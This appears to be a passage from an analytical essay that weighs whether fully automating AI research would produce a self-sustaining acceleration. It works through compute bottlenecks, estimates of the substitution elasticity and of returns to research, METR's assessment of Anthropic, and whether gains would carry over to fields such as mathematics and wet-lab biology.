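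The real limit is probably lower, because handing over the work makes the choices harder. As one of Owen's interviewees pointed out, researchers learn about an experiment by writing its code. If they delegate the coding, they have to learn this from a report instead. If reading and checking such reports raised people's share from 5% to 15% of the original work, research could go at most 6.7 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem to some extent, since its staff and their AI models generate far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

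On the other hand, researchers who no longer write code have more time to think about what to test. If that raised the share of useful experiments from one in ten to one in seven, the laboratory would get about 1.4 times as many useful experiments from the same compute, even if AI got no better at choosing them.

None of this rescues the strong version of the argument, which needs AI to choose the projects as well.

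## Would scarce compute and slow experiments cancel the speed-up?

Even a researcher with excellent taste has to test ideas, and tests need chips and time. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems match top researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier company already has enough chips to run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Frontier companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The second objection to premise 4 is that these AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

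### What experiment compute buys

If an idea helps a small model, researchers try it on larger ones, and only the best ideas reach the final training run. Suppose a year's experiments can use a third as much compute as that final run. That would be enough for one test using a third of the final run's compute, or about 333 tests using a thousandth of it each. The laboratory has to choose between trying many ideas on small models and finding out whether a few of them work on large ones.

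Small tests aren't enough, because some ideas work better at one size than another. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it uses little. A laboratory that had tested it only on tiny models might have dropped it. Other ideas, like the supervision method that Anthropic's agents found, work better in small models than in large ones. Researchers can't use small models to answer some questions at all. For example, if a model never solves a hard coding task, they can't use it to learn how well reinforcement learning on such tasks would work.

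Time is a separate limit. Training is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. A run of 500,000 steps at five seconds each takes about 29 days, no matter how many researchers there are. More chips can shorten each step, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results before the next step can begin. The researchers can do other work in the meantime, but thinking faster won't help if their next decision depends on the result.

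### Research output from labour and compute

A standard formula from economics shows how much a fixed supply of compute would matter. In it, L is research labour, including work by AI systems, and C is experiment compute, both measured relative to today's level. The weight a represents how much compute contributes to output, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between labour and compute.

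Output = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1, this becomes C^a × L^(1 − a). Suppose labour and compute have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and automation gives the laboratory 30 times as much labour.

| Elasticity | Output with 30 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5 times | No limit |
| 1 | 5.5 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
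| Near 0 | No increase | No increase |

At an elasticity of 2, researchers can largely replace experiments with careful thought. Near zero, each useful result needs its own share of compute, so extra researchers can't contribute without more compute. At 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.8, and adding still more labour helps little.

The modest version of the argument can hold with an elasticity of 0.5, since research at nearly double speed still brings dates forward. The strong version is harder to defend, because with the speed-up capped at a factor of 2, better AI researchers soon stop making research any faster unless they also use the chips more efficiently.

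The weights matter too. If the elasticity were 1 and labour had a weight of 20%, multiplying labour by 30 would only double output.

### Estimating the elasticity from company data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated staff numbers, average pay, the price of renting chips, and the compute used for training and for research.

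Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how companies responded to prices. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use the same amount of compute per researcher at an elasticity of 0, twice as much at 1, and four times as much at 2. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it per employee that they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. Labour and compute are therefore good substitutes in this baseline model.

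The baseline model counts raw compute, so it doesn't account for the growing size of frontier models. In an alternative model, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the frontier scale. If the price of a calculation halves but a frontier model needs eight times as many calculations, a frontier-scale experiment costs four times as much. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies didn't replace them with labour. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

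Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data.

| Data | Baseline model | Frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is under 1, the threshold below which they no longer count labour and compute as substitutes. This hardly matters for the modest version, because the gap between 0.89 and zero is far more important than the gap between 0.89 and 1. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 still turns 30 times the labour into about 4.6 times the output, and the ceiling on output from adding labour alone is hundreds of times the starting level.

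The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". With a fixed ratio, the number of frontier-scale experiments in the alternative model never changes, so the data can't show what companies do when it does. The alternative model explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the baseline, but the assumed ratio puts training compute on both sides of the alternative model's equation, which makes a good fit easy to get.

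The baseline has problems too. If it were correct, accounting for training compute shouldn't change the answer, but it changes it completely. Chips became cheaper and models grew over the same years, so 27 observations aren't enough to tell whether companies bought more compute because it was cheap or because larger models required it. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

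Automation would suddenly give companies far more labour per chip. Even perfect records from these years would not show the effect of such a change, because companies had more compute per employee as time went on, and nobody has observed a laboratory in the opposite situation.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a large speed-up think automated researchers would find ways to need less compute. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects most of the suggestions.

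Researchers could run small experiments and use them to predict what would happen in a large model. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that scaling up a known method can have quite predictable results, but not that small tests can reveal which new method will work best at full size. Small tests of the transformer, for example, could have misled people. In Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, a fixed skill at prediction only changes how many experiments the laboratory starts with. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting, so that each round of research needed less compute than the last.

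Better code and fewer bugs are more likely to help. Suppose bugs waste a fifth of a laboratory's experiment compute. If AI catches all of them beforehand, the laboratory can run 1.25 times as many useful experiments. If AI also monitors the runs and stops half of them halfway through, because the answer is already clear, the laboratory can run about 1.67 times as many. This would raise output by two-thirds even at an elasticity near zero. Agents can already do much of this work. But a laboratory can remove a bug only once, and well-optimised code leaves less room for improvement. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%.

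More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Eth and Davidson note that if a researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Suppose a new method makes training ten times as efficient. A laboratory can then repeat its old experiments with a tenth of the compute. But if it also uses the method to train a much more capable model with the same compute as the old one, a test at one-tenth of the new model's scale takes as much compute as a test at one-tenth of the old model's scale did. Whitfill and Wu make this point, as do Chan and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson accept that experiments far below the frontier may not be very informative.

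A laboratory could avoid this by using some of the gain to run more experiments instead of training a larger model, though its best model would improve more slowly for a while. If small experiments are informative enough, the laboratory won't need to test near the frontier. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier models, and they call the evidence on the compute bottleneck mixed.

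The most speculative suggestion is that a huge amount of labour would change the kind of research laboratories do. They could focus on work that uses little compute, such as better prompts, short additional training, and software that lets a model use tools. They could also spend the equivalent of years thinking about an experiment before running it. Eth and Davidson even imagine AI researchers abandoning machine learning and designing AI systems by hand.

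AI's history gives little support to that last idea, because methods that use a lot of compute have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human ingenuity. Eth and Davidson reply that compute was growing much faster than the number of researchers, so ingenuity might win if labour became the plentiful input. That is a fair reason to doubt that the pattern will always hold. But people could always work on methods that need little compute, and those in laboratories short of chips had good reason to. Automated researchers would probably find some savings that people have missed, but nobody knows whether these would amount to a factor of 1.5 or 15.

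### Shortening the training runs

None of these savings helps much if researchers still have to wait for the next model to train. Suppose a laboratory spends three months on research and then three months training a model. If research becomes ten times as fast but training takes just as long, the cycle takes 3.3 months instead of six, so the laboratory produces models only 1.8 times as fast. In practice, the limit is less strict because the two stages overlap and researchers can keep improving a finished model with further training.

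Training runs could also become shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, a run takes two months, and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. The laboratory could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. If each run took three-quarters as long as the one before, even an endless series of runs would finish within eight months, or within 20 months if each took nine-tenths as long.

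This calculation works only if each generation brings enough new efficiency to shorten the next training run, and the laboratory can't use the same gain twice. It also leaves out the time needed to evaluate each model. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion without preventing it. They cite Davidson's estimate that this delay would make the period between fully automated research and superhuman AI up to about three times as long. Chan and colleagues are less sure, and say there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes would hold back progress.

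### Greenblatt's case for a large speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt expects full automation to speed up AI progress greatly even if it doesn't start a self-sustaining loop. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time. If that lab would make much less algorithmic progress than today's labs, they argue, then a lab with many fast automated researchers should make much more.

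The formula shows a weakness in this argument. With equal weights and a thirtieth of today's labour, output falls to 18% of its present level at an elasticity of 1, to 6% at 0.5, and to 3% near zero. The low elasticities that hurt the slow laboratory most also leave the fast one with almost no gain, so the slow laboratory's low output shows that labour matters without showing that more of it would help.

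Companies choose how to divide their money between staff and chips. If extra researchers were of little use without more chips, a sensible company would stop hiring at about that point. This weakens one answer supporters can give, that it would be a strange coincidence if today's laboratories had exactly as many researchers as their chips could keep busy.

Another part of the case avoids this problem because it concerns growing compute. Today, a laboratory that doubles its compute still has the same staff, so with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5 its output rises by only a third. After full automation, new chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so both inputs double and output doubles at any elasticity. The *Speed-up calculator* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, incorporates Greenblatt's point and assumes that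 compute keeps growing at a constant rate after automation. If compute growth has slowed by then, the speed-up will start from a slower pace.

Forethought has also modelled what happens if compute doesn't grow at all, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The model assumes that 30 AI systems replace each researcher, each as capable as that person and thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labour. Forethought thinks the initial speed-up would probably be more than 3 times. In the equal-weights formula, that much labour would produce such a speed-up only if the elasticity were above about 0.6. Forethought's conclusion therefore requires labour and compute to be much easier to substitute for each other than in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, though they needn't be good substitutes.

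Critics of Greenblatt's case have asked why AI researchers that have only just reached human level would need fewer experiments for each success. If people acquire research taste mainly by seeing how experiments turn out, AI researchers can't acquire it faster than the chips can run experiments. This is a serious objection to speed-ups that rely on much better choices of experiment, but a weaker one to speed-ups from clean code and careful monitoring, which don't need exceptional taste.

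A further objection is that current models acquire deep new skills mainly when a company trains the next version. A model that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person may therefore be no quicker at research that requires mastering one new idea after another. If so, full automation would speed up routine improvements far more than the search for new methods. Models can already use notes and recent results without retraining, so the objection is probably overstated for small discoveries, but it might hold for ideas as novel as the transformer was.

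### What METR's finding adds

When METR assessed Anthropic, it "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" that would prevent further progress, as The Indian Express quotes it. Infobae reports that this finding covers algorithms, compute and data over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in the conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

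The recent acceleration in AI progress is some evidence against an elasticity near zero. In the spring, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that making engineering 1.6 times as fast had made overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. By October, METR's central estimates implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If labour were useless without more frontier-scale experiments, AI's help should have made little difference, unless it also made better use of the chips. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew how much compute Anthropic spends on experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but experiment compute could still have grown faster than before.

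METR's forecast also concerns a different situation from the formula's. Anthropic is still adding compute, and a company can move chips from serving customers to running experiments if the experiments become valuable enough. That might give it enough compute to keep progressing at twice the old pace for a year, but it could still run short if automation suddenly gave it 30 times the labour.

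## Would the speed-up feed on itself?

The modest version of the argument would be right if AI doubled a laboratory's pace for several years. The strong version is right only if the pace keeps rising even after compute stops growing. That depends on whether better AI increases research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Both effects can be large. Chan and colleagues expect that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seventy years to grow that much. But Chan and colleagues also point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed far more researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate, because the easiest discoveries came first.

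Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show when progress would accelerate. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need six and then 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need three and then 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Research gets harder in both cases, but each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore accelerates as long as the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by a factor of less than two.

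### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for this race. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The parameter β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much is lost when more researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work.

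Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, effort depends on the software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

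Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that nothing is lost by working in parallel, so λ = 1 and β = 1/r.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | About 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | About 26 months |
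| 3 | 0.63 times | About 16 months |

Progress can still be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month because automation has just added a lot of labour. The software then becomes about 30 times better in under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to a year's progress from software and hardware combined at the time they wrote. After that, progress slows down.

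When r is above 1, the equation implies infinite progress in a finite time. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson doubt this would happen soon after full automation. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing up, and that the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly 10^26. If AI could learn as efficiently as people, training could become at least 100 times as efficient, or between six and seven doublings.

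### Estimating r from past research

To estimate r, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure efficiency by how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and often measure effort by the number of people who publish papers in the field. If efficiency triples each year (about 1.6 doublings) while the number of researchers doubles, r is about 1.6.

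Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, mostly from work by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant, because the chess programs, linear programming and logic solvers don't rely on deep learning. The 90% range for image recognition runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is very rough, since it comes from dividing a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

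Their own best guess of r for AI software is higher, at about 1 to 4. They argue that the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which might double r, and new capabilities, which might double it again. The first adjustment is reasonable only if the number of people working on those later improvements grew no faster than the rest of the field. That seems doubtful, because reinforcement learning on language models was a small specialty a few years ago.

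Chan and colleagues rely on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists it as the estimate for language models, the most relevant of the three subfields.

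Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that r stays the same, no other bottleneck appears, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now.

That timing also depends on λ, which averages 1.4 in these estimates. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because people working in parallel usually duplicate some effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years, and if λ were 0.5, it would take over three and a half years. The acceleration would still happen, but governments and companies would have much longer to react.

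### Why r is so uncertain

The estimates may be too high because they come from years when compute grew very quickly. If extra compute caused half of the past efficiency gains, r at fixed compute would be about half as large, and every central estimate from Ho and Whitfill would fall below 1.

There is some evidence that progress depends heavily on growing compute. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a nearly 7,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training. This doesn't prove that progress would stop at fixed compute, because researchers who expected ever larger training runs had little reason to look for methods that work well without them.

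Other problems could make the estimates too high or too low. The number of automated researchers depends on how much compute a model needs to run, but the estimates measure how much it takes to train one. Counting authors can miss people in neighbouring fields and company staff who never publish. The estimates also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI. If one brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can, an increase in ability might be worth far more than the equation implies.

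Economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether the equations still work when a research workforce grows a hundredfold in a year or two. The historical data make r above 1 plausible for language models, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 if compute stopped growing.

### The loop before full automation

Current AI systems don't do all the research, so E isn't proportional to A. The question is therefore how much extra research effort each improvement in AI brings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and eight co-authors divide the loop into three links.

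The first link is from research effort to algorithmic efficiency. Both are assumed to have been tripling each year, so doubling research effort doubles efficiency. The second link is from efficiency to capability, where doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third link is from capability back to research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort again, which requires each point to add about 15%.

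Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. Here, research productivity covers the whole research effort, including compute, so this is harder than making each researcher 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues similarly think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

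The authors think even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI was little use to researchers at first and then improved quickly, the latest point may have added much more than 9%. In a note on the paper for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

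Ramez Naam is more sceptical and claims the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, whereas the gap in Cunningham's calculation is less than a factor of two. With the same 15% threshold, the gap would be as large as Naam's if AI's progress over those 16 points had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6. That multiplier was quite plausible for 2025 but looks low for late 2026.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may later fall back below it. Cunningham and his co-authors describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits further gains. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a process that uses half of a laboratory's training compute, it can make training at most twice as efficient. Such spurts seem especially likely with current agents, which do best on problems with a clear score.

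### More AI researchers, or better ones?

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, that the standard equation combines. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. He objects that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

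The speed-up feeds on itself only if AI both becomes more efficient and takes on new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people hold back everything else, and if it only takes on new tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more and more work. The returns to each kind of progress must therefore exceed 1. AI never does quite all the research in this model, but progress can still accelerate if the share left to people shrinks fast enough.

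Tadepalli measured capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If people did half of the research, their share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software, and only that part counts when compute is held fixed.

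| Returns to research | Baseline estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws.

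The efficiency figure is so uncertain because estimates of its main input vary widely. The ones he combined range from gains of about 9% a year, for improvements that don't depend on scale, to more than threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models. Used alone, the lowest estimate would give an efficiency return of about 0.1, and the highest about 1.4.

The capability figure looks too optimistic. It assumes that the difficulty of a research task depends only on how long it takes a person. By that measure, choosing the right research programme in an afternoon is easier than writing code for a week. METR's tasks are also much tidier than the work that OpenAI's researchers hand to their agents. If people keep the tasks that require research taste, the share of tasks left to them could stop shrinking well before it reaches 8%, and capability would be the bottleneck after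 all.

Tadepalli also leaves experiment compute out of his model, which makes his result more favourable to an explosion. On the other hand, AI that chose experiments better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain in the model. He acknowledges that other forecasts give this possibility a much larger role.

### Why a doubled pace isn't a self-sustaining loop

All these judgements came before METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It shows how fast AI is improving, but the strong version depends on whether each gain in AI speeds up progress more than the last one did.

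Suppose an AI assistant doubles a laboratory's research effort, but later versions are no more helpful, and the laboratory adds no people or chips. With β and λ both equal to 1, the growth rate doubles at first. Once the software is twice as good, further improvements are twice as hard to find, and the growth rate is back where it started. A single increase in effort therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily. For the loop to sustain itself, better software would have to add more than enough research effort to offset the increasing difficulty.

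These cases look alike early on. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, a fully automated laboratory would complete about 1.8 doublings in its first year at r = 0.7 and 2.3 at r = 1.5. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. But the laboratory would need decades to reach ten doublings at r = 0.7, and only about two years at r = 1.5.

METR's result allows a rough check on Cunningham's calculation without relying on staff surveys. AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If half of the progress without AI would have come from larger training runs, AI must have made software progress about 2.4 times as fast. Assuming research effort rose by the same factor over 16 points, each point increased it by 5–6%. If all the progress came from software, the figure is 3–4%. Anthropic's newest models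 have probably gained more than 16 points, which would lower both figures.

On these assumptions, the loop would have to be roughly three to four times stronger to sustain itself. This supports Cunningham's conclusion and suggests that the shortfall lies between his estimate and Naam's. But if nearly all of AI's contribution came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 12%, which is close to the threshold. Given METR's result, the loop is unlikely to have been self-sustaining for long, but the newest models could be near that threshold.

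The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic redacted from METR's report would help answer this question, because Tadepalli found that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model.

Even if AI progress could not keep accelerating on a fixed amount of compute, it could do so with more and better chips. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and AI can speed up research on the chips themselves. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled such links between industries. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. That is far slower than the months some forecasters expect from software alone.

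## If AI research were automated, would the missing capabilities follow?

AI research could speed up for years and still produce models that are good at little besides AI research. Under Premise 5, this would not happen, because faster research would supply whatever AI still lacks. The claim that AI need only take over AI research depends on that premise.

### Learning from less data

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra bases her case for premise 5 on systems that learn new skills, including controlling robots, from far less data. Suppose a model now needs 10,000 hours of recordings to learn to sort machine parts. A method 100 times as efficient would need 100 hours, which one robot could record in under a week. A company could then add hundreds of skills cheaply, much as it trains new employees.

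In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo finds two limits of current methods especially plausible: models need too much data, and they don't keep learning while they work. But he isn't sure that anyone has to overcome these limits before AI research speeds up dramatically. A company could make up for slow learning by pooling the experience of all its agents, giving them huge files of notes, and retraining them often. He expects new methods to arrive soon after research speeds up.

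Some skills may carry over to other fields without a new method. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated the gap between an AI system vastly better than any person at AI research and one vastly better at every intellectual task. They guessed that many of the first system's skills would transfer, and that covering the other fields would make up about two-fifths of the gap. They estimated that closing the whole gap would take people about 95 years without AI's help, but about two months if AI did the research. Their 80% range for the two-month estimate runs from about four days to more than a century.

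Such a wide range gives premise 5 little support. Steve Newman points out in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the estimate combines several guesses. One of the forecasters replied in the essay's comments that research taste is the key skill and is fairly general, though expertise in a field helps. AI Futures Project still describes its newer model's conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough".

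### Could automated research perfect the wrong methods?

Much current AI research consists of recombining known techniques, building training environments, and keeping whatever improves a score. Agents are well suited to this work. An automated laboratory might therefore quickly push current methods to their limit without reaching general intelligence. Its models might write superb code but need thousands of examples to learn a task that an apprentice learns in an afternoon.

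AI agents could score well on benchmarks and still lack some research skills. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, points out that benchmarks rarely test the backtracking and unconventional approaches that real research often needs.

One reply is that a laboratory can score the missing ability too, for example by giving a model an hour to practice an unfamiliar game and then measuring how well it plays. This would help, but a new method often starts out worse than a polished old one, and an agent that always keeps the highest-scoring method will discard it. The laboratory could reserve some chips for methods that do badly at first, but choosing which of them deserve more time would again take research taste.

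People have also overcome similar limits before. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the progress from AlphaGo, which learned Go from a vast number of games, to EfficientZero, which a few years later learned video games from about two hours of play. They estimated a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would require new science, such as more efficient learning. They guessed that this would take people 2 to 15 years without AI's help.

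How serious the objection is depends on what the laboratory has automated. If agents do only routine research, a dead end is quite possible, and people would have to find the way out, though with much better tools than they have now. But a superhuman AI researcher could by definition invent new methods as well as the best human researchers, so it would get stuck only where they would. The harder question is whether anyone can build such a system with current methods.

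### Data that research can't create

Many skills depend on information from outside the laboratory, such as which products customers return, why a factory machine keeps jamming, or how judges interpret a clause. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. This limit applies less to mathematics and coding, because answers there can be checked automatically. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, attributes AI's faster progress in such fields to how easy they are to automate, and warns against treating that progress as general scientific ability.

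More efficient learning reduces the number of cases a model needs, but not the time each case takes. If a contract usually takes three years to reach court, a company has to wait three years to see how a new kind of contract fares there, however many cases the model needs.

However, people learn their professions under the same conditions. A trainee lawyer sees few contracts tested in court and learns mostly from books, old judgments and colleagues. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would need about as much experience as one trainee, and the company could then copy it. The need for outside data is therefore a strong objection for models that learn as slowly as today's, but a weaker one for systems that learn as efficiently as people. The objection is stronger again for superhuman skill, because nobody has the experience needed to learn it.

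Some knowledge isn't written down. In a debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers knew things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating such jobs is profitable. She also expects a sufficiently general system to do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Training AI on the workers' knowledge requires the factories to cooperate before that knowledge is needed, and trial and error requires time on very expensive machines.

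Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease the shortage of human data, and their two-month estimate depends heavily on this. If just one of the 95 years of work consisted of waiting for outside results, that year alone would take about six times as long as they estimate for all 95. Lifland has since said that accounting for data would probably lengthen his forecasts a little.

### Two examples: mathematical proof and a wet laboratory

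A laboratory can make a model better at mathematical proof through research alone. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. The laboratory can give a model a million theorems to prove, keep the proofs that pass, and train the next model on them. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, says that generating and scoring large numbers of candidate solutions has already improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

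If AI research were fully automated, AI might already have nearly all the abilities it needs to prove theorems. It might still be poor at choosing theorems worth proving, because a proof checker accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones. The checker also can't confirm that a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Faster research could help with both problems without new equipment. But success in mathematics wouldn't show that other abilities would soon follow. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general.

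A wet laboratory, where people work with cells and chemicals, is very different. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that proposes and tests hypotheses about yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn from the results*, it used about 60,000 recorded relationships to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers tested hypotheses about five of the amino acids. A language model helped design the experiments, and robots moved liquids, grew the cells and took samples. People still did some of the physical work and set the limits of the research.

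There were already plenty of hypotheses, so a better model that produced ten times as many wouldn't have helped much without more tests. Suppose a robotic laboratory can grow 20 cultures at a time, and each takes three days.

| Results needed to learn a skill | Time if the laboratory runs 20 at once | Time if each test depends on the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 days | About 16 years |
| 200 | 30 days | About 20 months |
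| 20 | 3 days | 60 days |

When each round of tests requires growing cells, an AI system that learns from a hundredth of the data saves a lot of time. But the cells still grow at the same speed, and planning the next test in a second instead of a day saves at most a day per round.

On the day AI research was fully automated, AI might plan and interpret experiments better than any biologist. It would still lack the results of experiments nobody had run, and enough equipment to run them. It might also lack robots that could cope with a spill or a jammed pipette. Sisson reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) that robots already run experiments around the clock in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapy. Better control software would help. But according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, attaching a large model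 to a robot isn't enough, because the model needs continual physical feedback to correct it.

### Factories, robots and permits

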